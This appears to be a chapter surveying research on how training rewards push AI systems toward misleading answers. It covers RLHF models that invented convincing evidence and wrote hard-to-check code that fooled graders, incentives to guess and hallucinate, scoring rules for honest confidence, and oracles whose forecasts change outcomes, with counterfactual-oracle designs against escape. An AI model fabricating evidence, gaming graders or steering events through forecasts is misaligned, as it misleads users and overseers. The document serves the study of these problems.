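These results show what graders prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training exploits such weaknesses by having people judge the trained models.

The experiments used two tasks with known answers. QuALITY is a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. Several people had determined the correct answers with no time limit. For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and the most popular wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. APPS is a collection of difficult programming problems. The model wrote a program for each problem, which counted as correct only if it passed all of that problem's tests, 34 on average.

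The researchers started with two small models, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They first trained these on good examples and then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

- For QuALITY, one reward model imitated people who had judged arguments about the same kind of question.
- A second reward model for QuALITY used general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots.
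- For APPS, a program got a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this because their graders typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own. It matched the graders' verdicts almost as well as the graders matched one another.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had three minutes to read an answer, consult the passage and decide which option was correct. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and nobody told them whether the model had produced an answer before or after reinforcement learning. The evaluations took 150 hours in total.

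| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It shows the paper's best-known results: the share of wrong answers that people approved rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY and 18.3 points on APPS. The models hardly became more accurate. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4.

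Evaluators on QuALITY had two options, so random guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. Their error rate was only slightly below 50% before the AI was trained on judgements of arguments, and above 50% afterwards.

The evaluators' comments and the answers suggest how this happened. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. One evaluator approved a wrong answer about open-access publishing because of its invented statistics. The trained version also argued consistently for its choice, whereas the original sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

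The trained model's programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, and they often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one example, its program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed the evaluator's checks.

The evaluators used the full three minutes on QuALITY for both models. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness, and those models became more accurate and misled people far less often with their wrong answers.

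They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity, but it did little better than guessing on the models in this study. A similar detector had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. A developer therefore can't assume that a lie detector tested on a deliberately deceptive model will work on habits that a flawed reward produced by accident.

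### The dispute over the QuALITY result

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs might explain much of this result. They disputed that Wen and colleagues had shown models learning to mislead people under standard RLHF, but they didn't dispute that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had co-written the earlier study that used simulated thumbs-ups.

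Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found that the QuALITY reward models never saw the passage. Each received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of the passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough information to settle the questions, and it judged that the passage was insufficient in 88.6% of the training examples.

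Answering honestly could bring a model little benefit because it had so little text to read. A model that answered correctly whenever it had enough text, and guessed otherwise, would be right about 56% of the time. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, each of their models gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time and focused on arguing for that answer.

They then corrected the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave the whole passage to both the model and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, that can read longer texts. The model also reasoned before choosing an answer, and the reward model got new instructions. As the reward rose during training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment.

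To find out which change mattered, the critics kept the new model and instructions but took the missing text out again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full passage to learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't be the only reason the original model got worse, and the older model or the old instructions must have contributed. This conflicts with the critics' own summary, where they blame only the missing text.

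The two teams also measured different things. Chandna and colleagues count a case as reward hacking when the reward goes up and accuracy goes down. Wen and colleagues were concerned with approval rising while accuracy barely changes, which could still happen in a model whose accuracy is stuck near chance. Only human evaluators could show whether the corrected models mislead people, and Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. They had a small academic budget, and each training run occupied eight expensive processors for about three days.

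Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately limited what the reward model could see. They wanted to simulate hurried people who can't check a long document, and they noted that other research on supervising AI also uses judges who haven't read the passage. They said popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or directly rewarded it for doing so. They still describe the deception as unintended, but grant that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

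This reply is only partly convincing. Real graders often lack time, so a reward model that can't check an argument is a reasonable stand-in for some of them. But the paper didn't mention that the passages were missing. The judgements used for one of the reward models came from a 2024 study of AI debate by Khan and colleagues. The judges in that study hadn't read the whole story either, but they had help, including a tool that confirmed whether quotations were genuine. And withholding most of the passage from the model being trained takes away its chance to earn the reward honestly, rather than simulating a hurried grader.

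Human evaluators approved many more wrong answers after this training, and nobody has refuted that result. For QuALITY, it supports only the conclusion that training for approval can make a model more persuasive without making it more accurate when the model usually can't find the truth and the grader can't check its answers. It doesn't show that RLHF has this effect when the model and the grader both have the information they need, and the corrected experiment suggests that it may not.

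The APPS result has held up better. The critics found that about a third of the programming problems were cut off and that programs couldn't exceed 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But they didn't retrain the programming model, and they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The result's main limit is that the model earned full marks for passing two simple tests, which teaches it only to pass such tests, so the experiment mostly shows what happens when graders check very little.

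### Helping the grader

Developers can help graders detect falsehoods they would otherwise reward. With *critiques*, another AI points out possible faults in an answer before the grader judges it. With *debate*, two AIs argue for opposing answers and the grader decides between them. Both methods rely on the hope that people can recognise a fault they wouldn't have found alone. For example, a grader might never think to look up three cited trials on a supplement, but could quickly confirm a critic's claim that one of them doesn't exist.

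In the example with 1,000 questions, suppose a critic exposes 25 of the grader's 30 mistakes. The honest reporter then scores 995. A reporter that imitates the assisted grader can still score 1,000, but its advantage has fallen from 30 points to 5, and it has to predict the critic's effect as well as the grader's judgement. Assistance therefore helps on both sides of the earlier inequality, because it lowers $e$ and probably makes imitation harder.

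Bad criticism can undo some of this. If the critic also persuades the grader to abandon 10 correct verdicts, the grader makes 15 mistakes in total and the honest reporter scores 985. This is a danger if the critic is itself rewarded for changing the grader's mind, because training can then teach it to make misleading objections. In a debate, the opposing AI can answer such objections, but the grader still has to recognise which side is right.

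The corrected QuALITY experiment, a small test from 2025, helped the grader with evidence rather than criticism. The reward model received the full passage, a description of marks showing which quotations matched it word for word, and instructions not to trust the others. The marks were meant to catch the kind of invented evidence that had misled people in the original study. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, which is encouraging, but the model in training received the full passage at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from a better-informed grader. The grader was also a program that could process the whole passage, and a person with three minutes might gain much less from having it.

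Developers can also ask questions they already know the answers to. In the vault, one person could secretly tamper with the camera while another watches the video. The tamperer then grades the reporter, so a reporter that just repeats what the watcher would conclude loses points. For a chatbot, someone could plant a false trial in a set of documents and reward the AI for reporting that the trial is false. But people can plant only tricks they can think of, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could learn to recognise all of those and still keep quiet about one that only an AI would discover.

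They raise a similar objection to critiques and debate, even if these work as well as anyone hopes. Learning to predict something may take far less computation than learning to explain it. For example, training a system to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The assisted grader would then remain ignorant of some things that the AI uses in its predictions, and the AI would still be rewarded for imitating that grader.

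Until there is a complete solution, Christiano and colleagues suggest training several reporters with different data and penalties, and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. One report is enough to matter because a reporter that has learned to imitate people should rarely report tampering that people wouldn't report themselves. The method fails if every reporter has learned to imitate the grader. It also fails if training rewards reporters for disagreeing or for sounding alarming, because their reports would no longer be evidence of tampering.

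## Answers marked right or wrong against a key

When a program marks answers against a key, as with the verifiable rewards described earlier, the AI has nobody to convince. With a correct key, the honest reporter in the example with 1,000 questions would score 1,000 points, and the reporter that imitates the grader would lose a point for each of the 30 mistakes it copies. But the marking typically gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so an AI that isn't sure loses nothing by guessing.

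### Why guessing pays

Suppose an AI knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has one chance in four of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know. Guessing raises its score to about 70 but also makes it state about 30 falsehoods.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare such an AI to students who guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones. They show that under this kind of marking, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the AI believes about the correct answer, because some answer has a chance of being right and "I don't know" has none. If the key contains a date, a vague answer like "sometime in autumn" can't match it either, so the AI does better to guess a specific date such as "September 30". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer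 only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues also trace the guesses to the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn, but birthdays don't, so a model that has rarely or never seen a person's birthday can produce a plausible but wrong date. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the rate of such errors after this stage is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors and includes many examples of people admitting ignorance.

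Later training could remove these confident falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, points out that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist largely because popular tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used an AI grader with a ten-point scale, but an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a passable answer containing falsehoods.

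*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

This is good evidence that the tests favour guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause most hallucinations, because the researchers didn't measure how much a company's models would improve if the tests changed. Their argument is also mainly about the scores companies use to compare and select models. A company may never train a model on a test but still choose the data and methods that raise the model's score.

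### When a bluff is deception

When answers are marked against a key, a model that guesses "September 30" is rewarded if the date happens to be right, whether or not any reader believes it. The same is true of a student guessing on a machine-marked exam, whereas a student who bluffs in an essay gains only if the examiner believes the bluff. The model's guess isn't deception as defined earlier, because the false belief isn't what earns the reward, although the user may end up just as misinformed.

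The key gives the same credit for "September 30" as for "I'm only guessing, but September 30". The confident tone becomes deceptive if users or a reward model reward it because it gets the answer believed. A company that combines both kinds of reward could therefore teach its AI to guess, through the key, and to hide that it is guessing, through the reward for being believed.

Some tests also use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the key. Kalai and colleagues note that the model may occasionally accept an incorrect bluff. An AI trained to exploit such mistakes would again be like the student writing an essay.

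### Deducting points for errors

A developer can make guessing less attractive by deducting points for wrong answers. Let $p$ be the chance that the AI's answer is right, and $t$ the confidence above which the developer wants it to answer. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs $t/(1-t)$. Answering then pays on average when

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p(1-t)>(1-p)\,t,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>t$$

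With $t=0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, with $t=0.75$ it is 3, and with $t=0.9$ it is 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the second figure as 2.) In the example with 100 questions, a penalty of 3 means that a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right loses 2 points on average. The AI that guesses now scores about −20, while the honest one still scores 60.

Deductions work better here than with the satisfaction button, because a correct key catches every wrong answer without relying on vigilant users. But if the key is faulty, large deductions punish correct answers, as they did when users made false accusations. An AI can also try to learn how the scoring program works. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI agents had done this.

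Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that several national exams have used. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the stakes, since making up the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than making up the capacity of an elevator. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses readily will do better under some penalties and one that often abstains will do better under others. Stating the penalty lets a single model do well under all of them by guessing when errors carry no penalty and abstaining when the penalty is high.

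An experiment in the paper tested how scoring affects the incentive to reduce hallucinations, using a simple filter on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the results when the question didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the paper's rounded scores, so they may be off by about a percentage point.

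| Model | Correct, no filter | Wrong, no filter | Correct, with filter | Wrong, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The filter removed many more wrong answers than correct ones, but a company that looks only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. The filter would improve all four models' scores if each wrong answer were penalized by more than about half a point.

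The models also adjusted when the question stated the scoring. With a one-point penalty, GPT-5's average score without the filter rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question mentioned the penalty, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But the models were still badly overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the filter, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

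Kalai and colleagues' experiment shows that scoring answers with stated penalties would give companies a reason to adopt a filter. It doesn't show that training with this scoring would teach a model when to abstain, because they didn't train a model that way. Users rarely say how confident they want an AI to be before it answers, as the researchers acknowledge, so a model would also have to judge the stakes of an ordinary question for itself.

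### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer could instead let the AI answer every question and reward it for stating accurately how likely it is to be right. This requires a *proper scoring rule*, a score that is best on average when the AI states its true belief, provided that the statement doesn't affect the outcome. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared error of a stated probability. If the AI states confidence $q$, and $a$ is 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is $(q-a)^2$, and lower is better. With a true chance $p$ of being right, the average is

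$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The AI's stated confidence affects only the first term, which is smallest when $q=p$. Both overconfidence and false modesty make the score worse.

On its own, the Brier score has a loophole. An AI can get a perfect score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for being correct. Their reward and its average are

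$$R=a-(q-a)^2,\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the AI does best by stating $q=p$, which earns $p^2$ on average. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a user asks the AI when a trial of the sleep supplement began, and it gives 2014 a 60% chance and 2015 a 30% chance. Answering "2014" with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average, while claiming certainty about 2014 earns only 0.20. Answering "2015" with 30% confidence earns 0.09, and deliberately giving a wrong year with 0% confidence earns nothing.

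The logarithmic score, another common proper scoring rule, doesn't work in this combination because its penalty grows without limit as the AI becomes more confident in a wrong answer. An AI that is 60% sure would average about −0.07 for its honest answer, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence and earn 0. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds the one point that a correct answer earns.

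This reward is closely related to the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues describe an equivalent version of their scheme in which a correct answer earns 1, an error earns 0 and abstaining earns $t$. Suppose a developer picks $t$ at random between 0 and 1, and the AI answers whenever its stated confidence $q$ is above $t$. Its average score is then

$$\int_0^q a\,dt+\int_q^1 t\,dt=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1+a-(q-a)^2\right)$$

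Damani and colleagues use this reward on a different scale. Rewarding stated confidence is therefore like testing the AI at every threshold at once.

Damani and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with either the ordinary right-or-wrong reward or the combined one. Some copies trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of these questions so that the answers would often be uncertain. Other copies trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. To measure calibration, they grouped answers by stated confidence and averaged, across the groups, the gap between that confidence and the share of answers that were right.

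| Training and test questions | Correct, ordinary reward | Correct, combined reward | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, tested on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, tested on mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, tested on five other sets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

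The ordinary reward left the model very overconfident. On HotpotQA it was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would have if it claimed to be certain of every answer. The untrained model was also badly calibrated, but ordinary training made calibration worse on the six other datasets, where the untrained model's error was 0.40.

A model could achieve a low calibration error by always stating its average accuracy, but that wouldn't help a user decide which answers to trust. After training with the combined reward, though, the model stated higher confidence in a right HotpotQA answer than in a wrong one about 69% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, after ordinary training. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward made most of the difference.

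The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. A calibration error of 0.21 is still large. Outside its training subject, the model also sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question and assigned them confidences that added up to more than 100%. The experiments used one small model and questions with short answers, so they don't show how well the method would work on long answers from a leading chatbot.

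### The cost of refusing

Any penalty that discourages wrong guesses also discourages some right ones. If the penalty makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, an AI that is 85% sure should abstain. On 100 such questions, its users avoid about 15 errors but lose about 85 correct answers. That may be sensible for drug doses, but it would make the AI much less useful for film trivia.

In tests of four models on SimpleQA, the filter reduced Grok 4's share of correct answers by 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 left about a third of the questions unanswered even without the filter, and its share of correct answers rose from 37% to 46% when the question included an instruction to make its best guess.

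More recent models also differ in how they make this trade-off. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises wrong guesses and lets models abstain. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, released an update, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. Its results include a net score, which is in effect the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, although it was less accurate. Its published results imply that it got about 59% right and only 5% wrong.

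Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model didn't get right, this is the share it answered wrongly rather than partly or not at all. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. But its net score wasn't among the top three, so it got fewer than half the questions right and left about half or more unanswered or only partly answered. A low hallucination rate can therefore come from frequent refusals as well as broad knowledge. These results don't show which rewards the companies used to train the models.

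Penalties could cause a further problem during training. A model that is right 40% of the time on a set of hard questions averages −1.4 points per answer with a penalty of 3, so it earns more by abstaining. Once it abstains on almost all of them, training has few correct answers to reinforce, and the model may never learn to answer questions it could have mastered. The combined reward avoids this, because even an answer that is unlikely to be right, given with honest confidence $p$, earns $p^2$ on average, which is never negative.

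Stating confidence also leaves the decision to the user, who can reject an answer with 60% confidence about a drug dose and accept one about a film. But percentages can sound odd in conversation, as in Kalai and colleagues' example of an AI that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday. Users may also ignore the number, and a long answer would need a separate confidence for each claim.

### What a key leaves out

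A key usually covers only a small part of an answer. For the supplement, it might contain the number of people in the trial or the two-minute difference in how fast they fell asleep. An answer could give both figures correctly, focus on the happiest participants, leave out the side effects, and still receive full marks. The training by Damani and colleagues had a similar gap. The model had to write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, but the reward checked only that the analysis was there. In mathematics, these analyses stayed generic and often didn't refer to particular steps in the solution.

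Strict marking can encourage omissions. For long answers such as biographies, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting the whole answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they say degrees of error would be more natural. Suppose a fully true answer scores 1 point and an error loses 3. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%, so the answer scores about −0.6 on average. An answer with only two of the claims is fully true about 90% of the time and scores about 0.6 on average. The AI therefore scores higher by leaving out eight claims, and it gets no extra credit for keeping the ones the user most needs.

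A key also can't reflect what the user meant. If someone asks about phones and means landlines, an AI that asks which kind they mean gets no credit under right-or-wrong marking, while one that guesses might. Many important questions, like the one about the supplement, have no key. A developer can train on questions that have one and hope that honesty about uncertainty carries over to the rest. In the experiments by Damani and colleagues, it carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions, and even those had keys, which were needed to measure the error.

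## Predictions that change what they predict

A program can also score an oracle's forecasts by comparing them with what later happens, such as whether a bank fails this year, so nobody has to judge whether they sound right. But customers who read a forecast that the bank will fail may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The proper scoring rules described earlier reward an honest probability only if stating it doesn't affect the outcome. If it does, an oracle can improve its score by choosing a forecast that changes the outcome.

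### A bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes the oracle's forecast $q$, the probability that a bank will fail, and more customers withdraw their money the worse the forecast looks. The true chance of failure is then

$$f(q)=0.1+0.8q$$

If the oracle forecasts 20%, the true chance becomes 26%, so the forecast is wrong as soon as people read it. Only $q=0.5$ stays correct after people read it. Such a forecast is called a *fixed point*, and here it is the only one the newspaper can honestly publish.

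The average Brier loss, for which lower is better, is

$$(q-f(q))^2+f(q)\,(1-f(q))=0.25-0.6\,(q-0.5)^2$$

The two terms on the left are again the penalty for misstating the probability and the unpredictability of the event. This oracle can also reduce the second, by pushing the bank toward near-certain survival or failure. The honest forecast of 50% loses 0.25, the worst result possible. Forecasts of 0% and 100% each lose 0.10, although both are off by ten percentage points. These two forecasts score the same, even though the bank has a 10% chance of failing after the first and a 90% chance after the second.

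A forecast of 100% is deceptive in the sense defined earlier, because customers come to believe something false and their reaction earns the reward. But not every kind of training would lead to a deceptive forecast, even though the honest one scores poorly. Reinforcement learning would push a forecast that starts below 50% toward 0%, and one that starts above 50% toward 100%. Supervised learning treats the recorded outcome as given and moves the forecast toward it. An oracle that started at 10% and retrained after each publication would move to 18%, then 24.4%, then 29.5%, and eventually settle near 50%. Its forecast would then be honest, but the bank would be five times as likely to fail as with a forecast of 0%.

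### What better scoring can fix

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes favours a dishonest forecast, even when there is exactly one honest forecast and the world dampens the influence of predictions. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest, unless it lies at an extreme such as 0% or 100%. A small departure from an honest forecast barely lowers the expected score, so any benefit from making the event more predictable is enough for some misstatement to score higher.

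For the Brier score and a yes-or-no event, their bound on the error is simple. If $L$ is the most that the true probability can move for each point the forecast moves, the best-scoring forecast satisfies

$$|q-f(q)|\le L\,|q-0.5|$$

Weak influence therefore causes small errors. Suppose the chance of failure were $0.18+0.1q$, so that the honest forecast is 20%. The best-scoring forecast is about 16%, although the true chance would then be almost 20%. This misstatement lowers the average loss by only about 0.001, compared with 0.15 in the original example, so training would push the model toward it much less strongly.

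Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes, where forecasts influenced the probabilities in randomly chosen ways. Over 948 runs, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth was 0.10. This average comes from the best-scoring forecasts in a simulated world, so it doesn't show how far real forecasting systems distort their answers.

Their bank-run example has three honest forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, because readers react differently at different levels of alarm. Under their formula, a false forecast of certain failure makes the true chance of failure 94.6%. Its average Brier loss is therefore 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecasts of 10% and 90%, so in this example the score favours the bank's failure over its survival.

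For yes-or-no events, a developer can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, if the developer knows a limit on how much the forecast can influence the event. But the penalties must then vary enormously. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human forecaster millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. An AI trained with such a rule might barely learn to predict events with a probability near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Even the special rules for yes-or-no events favour some honest forecasts over others, so they can give the oracle a reason to prefer that a bank fail.

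In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. He constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues reach broader negative results because they allow forecasts to affect events in more ways.

A different approach is to ask for *conditional* forecasts. The newspaper could ask how likely the bank is to fail if the government guarantees deposits, and separately how likely it is to fail if the government doesn't. If the forecast affects the bank only through the government's decision, each question has one correct answer, whatever the oracle says. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that this approach ensures that a correct forecast exists but doesn't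 solve the problem of incentives.

In an example they adapt, a decision-maker chooses between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the decision-maker picks the better action and the forecaster's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives the better action a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the other one, and the expected loss falls to 0.19 because that action's result is easier to predict. Nobody discovers the lie because the decision-maker never tries the better action.

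Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and propose two solutions. One is to reward the forecaster for how well the decision turns out, plus a small reward for accuracy. This aligns the forecaster with the decision-maker, but someone must first write down what counts as a good result, which is the difficulty that led people to propose oracles.

The other repair removes the reward for making events predictable. Suppose $n$ comparable banks each receive the forecast $q$, and a share $\hat p$ of them fail. The forecaster's penalty is

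$$(\hat p-q)^2-\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n-1}$$

The subtraction corrects for chance, so on average only the squared misstatement remains. With the original bank formula, this average is $0.04(q-0.5)^2$, which is zero only for the honest forecast. The method needs at least two comparable cases, so it doesn't work for a one-off event. It also steers the oracle toward a forecast of 50%, after which half the banks fail, even though perhaps only a tenth would have failed if nobody had published a forecast.

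### The Predict-O-Matic

The arithmetic shows which forecasts score best, but not how a machine built only to predict would come to influence events. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story about such a machine by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, became a focus of this debate.

According to the story, selection alone could produce self-fulfilling forecasts. If many prediction strategies compete inside the machine and the accurate ones gain influence, a strategy whose forecasts bring themselves about will look accurate. It gains the most when the competing strategies didn't predict the outcome. Demski compares this to an assassination market, where someone can bet on a death that nobody expects and then arrange it. A strategy can gain influence this way without wanting it, as long as it makes forecasts that come true because people believe them.

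John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, objected that the machine might not recognize itself in its model of the world. It could model the Predict-O-Matic as a device that makes accurate predictions, just as it models banks and newspapers, without identifying that device as the one now choosing an answer. It would then have no reason to choose answers for their effects.

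This objection applies well to a machine that plans but less well to selection, because self-fulfilling forecasts can score well even if the machine doesn't recognise itself. Rubi and Johannes also point out, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, that the machine may need to predict what the device in its model will say in order to predict the bank's future accurately. That device is modelling a similar device, and so on, until the machine arrives at a forecast consistent with all the others. It could therefore output a fixed point without choosing it for its consequences. They think this might be safer than a machine that picks among fixed points to serve some goal, but nobody would control which one it reached.

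A reader of the story made a narrower complaint about one part, where the machine seems to influence someone's personality in a way that makes its predictions less accurate in the short term. It isn't clear why training that rewards only the accuracy of the current prediction would produce that behaviour.

A developer usually trains a forecaster on events that have already happened, which its answers couldn't have affected. A policy that predicts what will happen after people read its answer can do as well on these data as one that predicts what would have happened if nobody had read it, so the data don't determine which policy the forecaster learns. Rubi and Johannes stress that the difference would appear only when people use the forecaster.

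### Rewarding the oracle only when nobody reads it

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed the *counterfactual oracle*, which removes the reward for influencing events. They assume a worst case in which the oracle is superintelligent, tries to maximise its reward, and has at least one possible answer that would persuade people to release it from confinement.

For each question, the procedure is as follows:

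1. Someone asks about something that a program can later check, such as whether the bank will fail this year.
2. The oracle gives an answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
3. A random draw decides, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*.
4. After an erasure, nobody reads the answer. An automated system waits for the event, compares it with the answer and gives the reward.
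5. Without an erasure, the oracle gets zero reward and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

If $S(F,o)$ is a proper score for answer $o$ when the outcome is $F$, and $E$ is the erasure, the oracle's expected reward is

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[S(F,o)\mid E]$$

The oracle earns no reward for answers that people read, however much they do in response. It earns a reward only when its answer is erased before anyone sees it, and an unseen answer can't affect the outcome. The oracle therefore does best by stating the probability the event would have if nobody saw its answer.

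Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing when customers see no forecast. The counterfactual oracle predicts 10%. Once the newspaper publishes this, some customers withdraw their money and the true chance rises to $0.1+0.8\times0.1=18\%$. The forecast was accurate for the world in which nobody read it, but readers who don't know this will misunderstand it. They could correct the forecast if they knew how people react to forecasts, but they may have wanted an oracle partly because they didn't know this.

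Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 after the network predicted 6. To match the company's profit after people read the prediction, the network would have had to predict 10.5, since $0.7\times6+0.6\times10.5=10.5$. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly for erased answers, but its error on the answers people read never approached zero. The rule produced the intended kind of answer, but a network this simple can't show whether the rule would restrain an oracle that is trying to escape.

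*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the design with diagrams whose arrows represent causes. For an ordinary oracle, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world and another from the state of the world to the reward, so the oracle can gain by using its answer to affect the world. The design breaks this path in both of its modes. In what the paper calls read mode, the reward is always zero, which removes the arrow from the world to the reward. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, which removes the arrow from the answer to the world.

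In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) draw the same design with two copies of the world. People read the answer in one copy, while the reward depends only on the other. Both diagrams show what a developer has to ensure, but they can't rule out a causal link in the real system that the developer forgot to draw.

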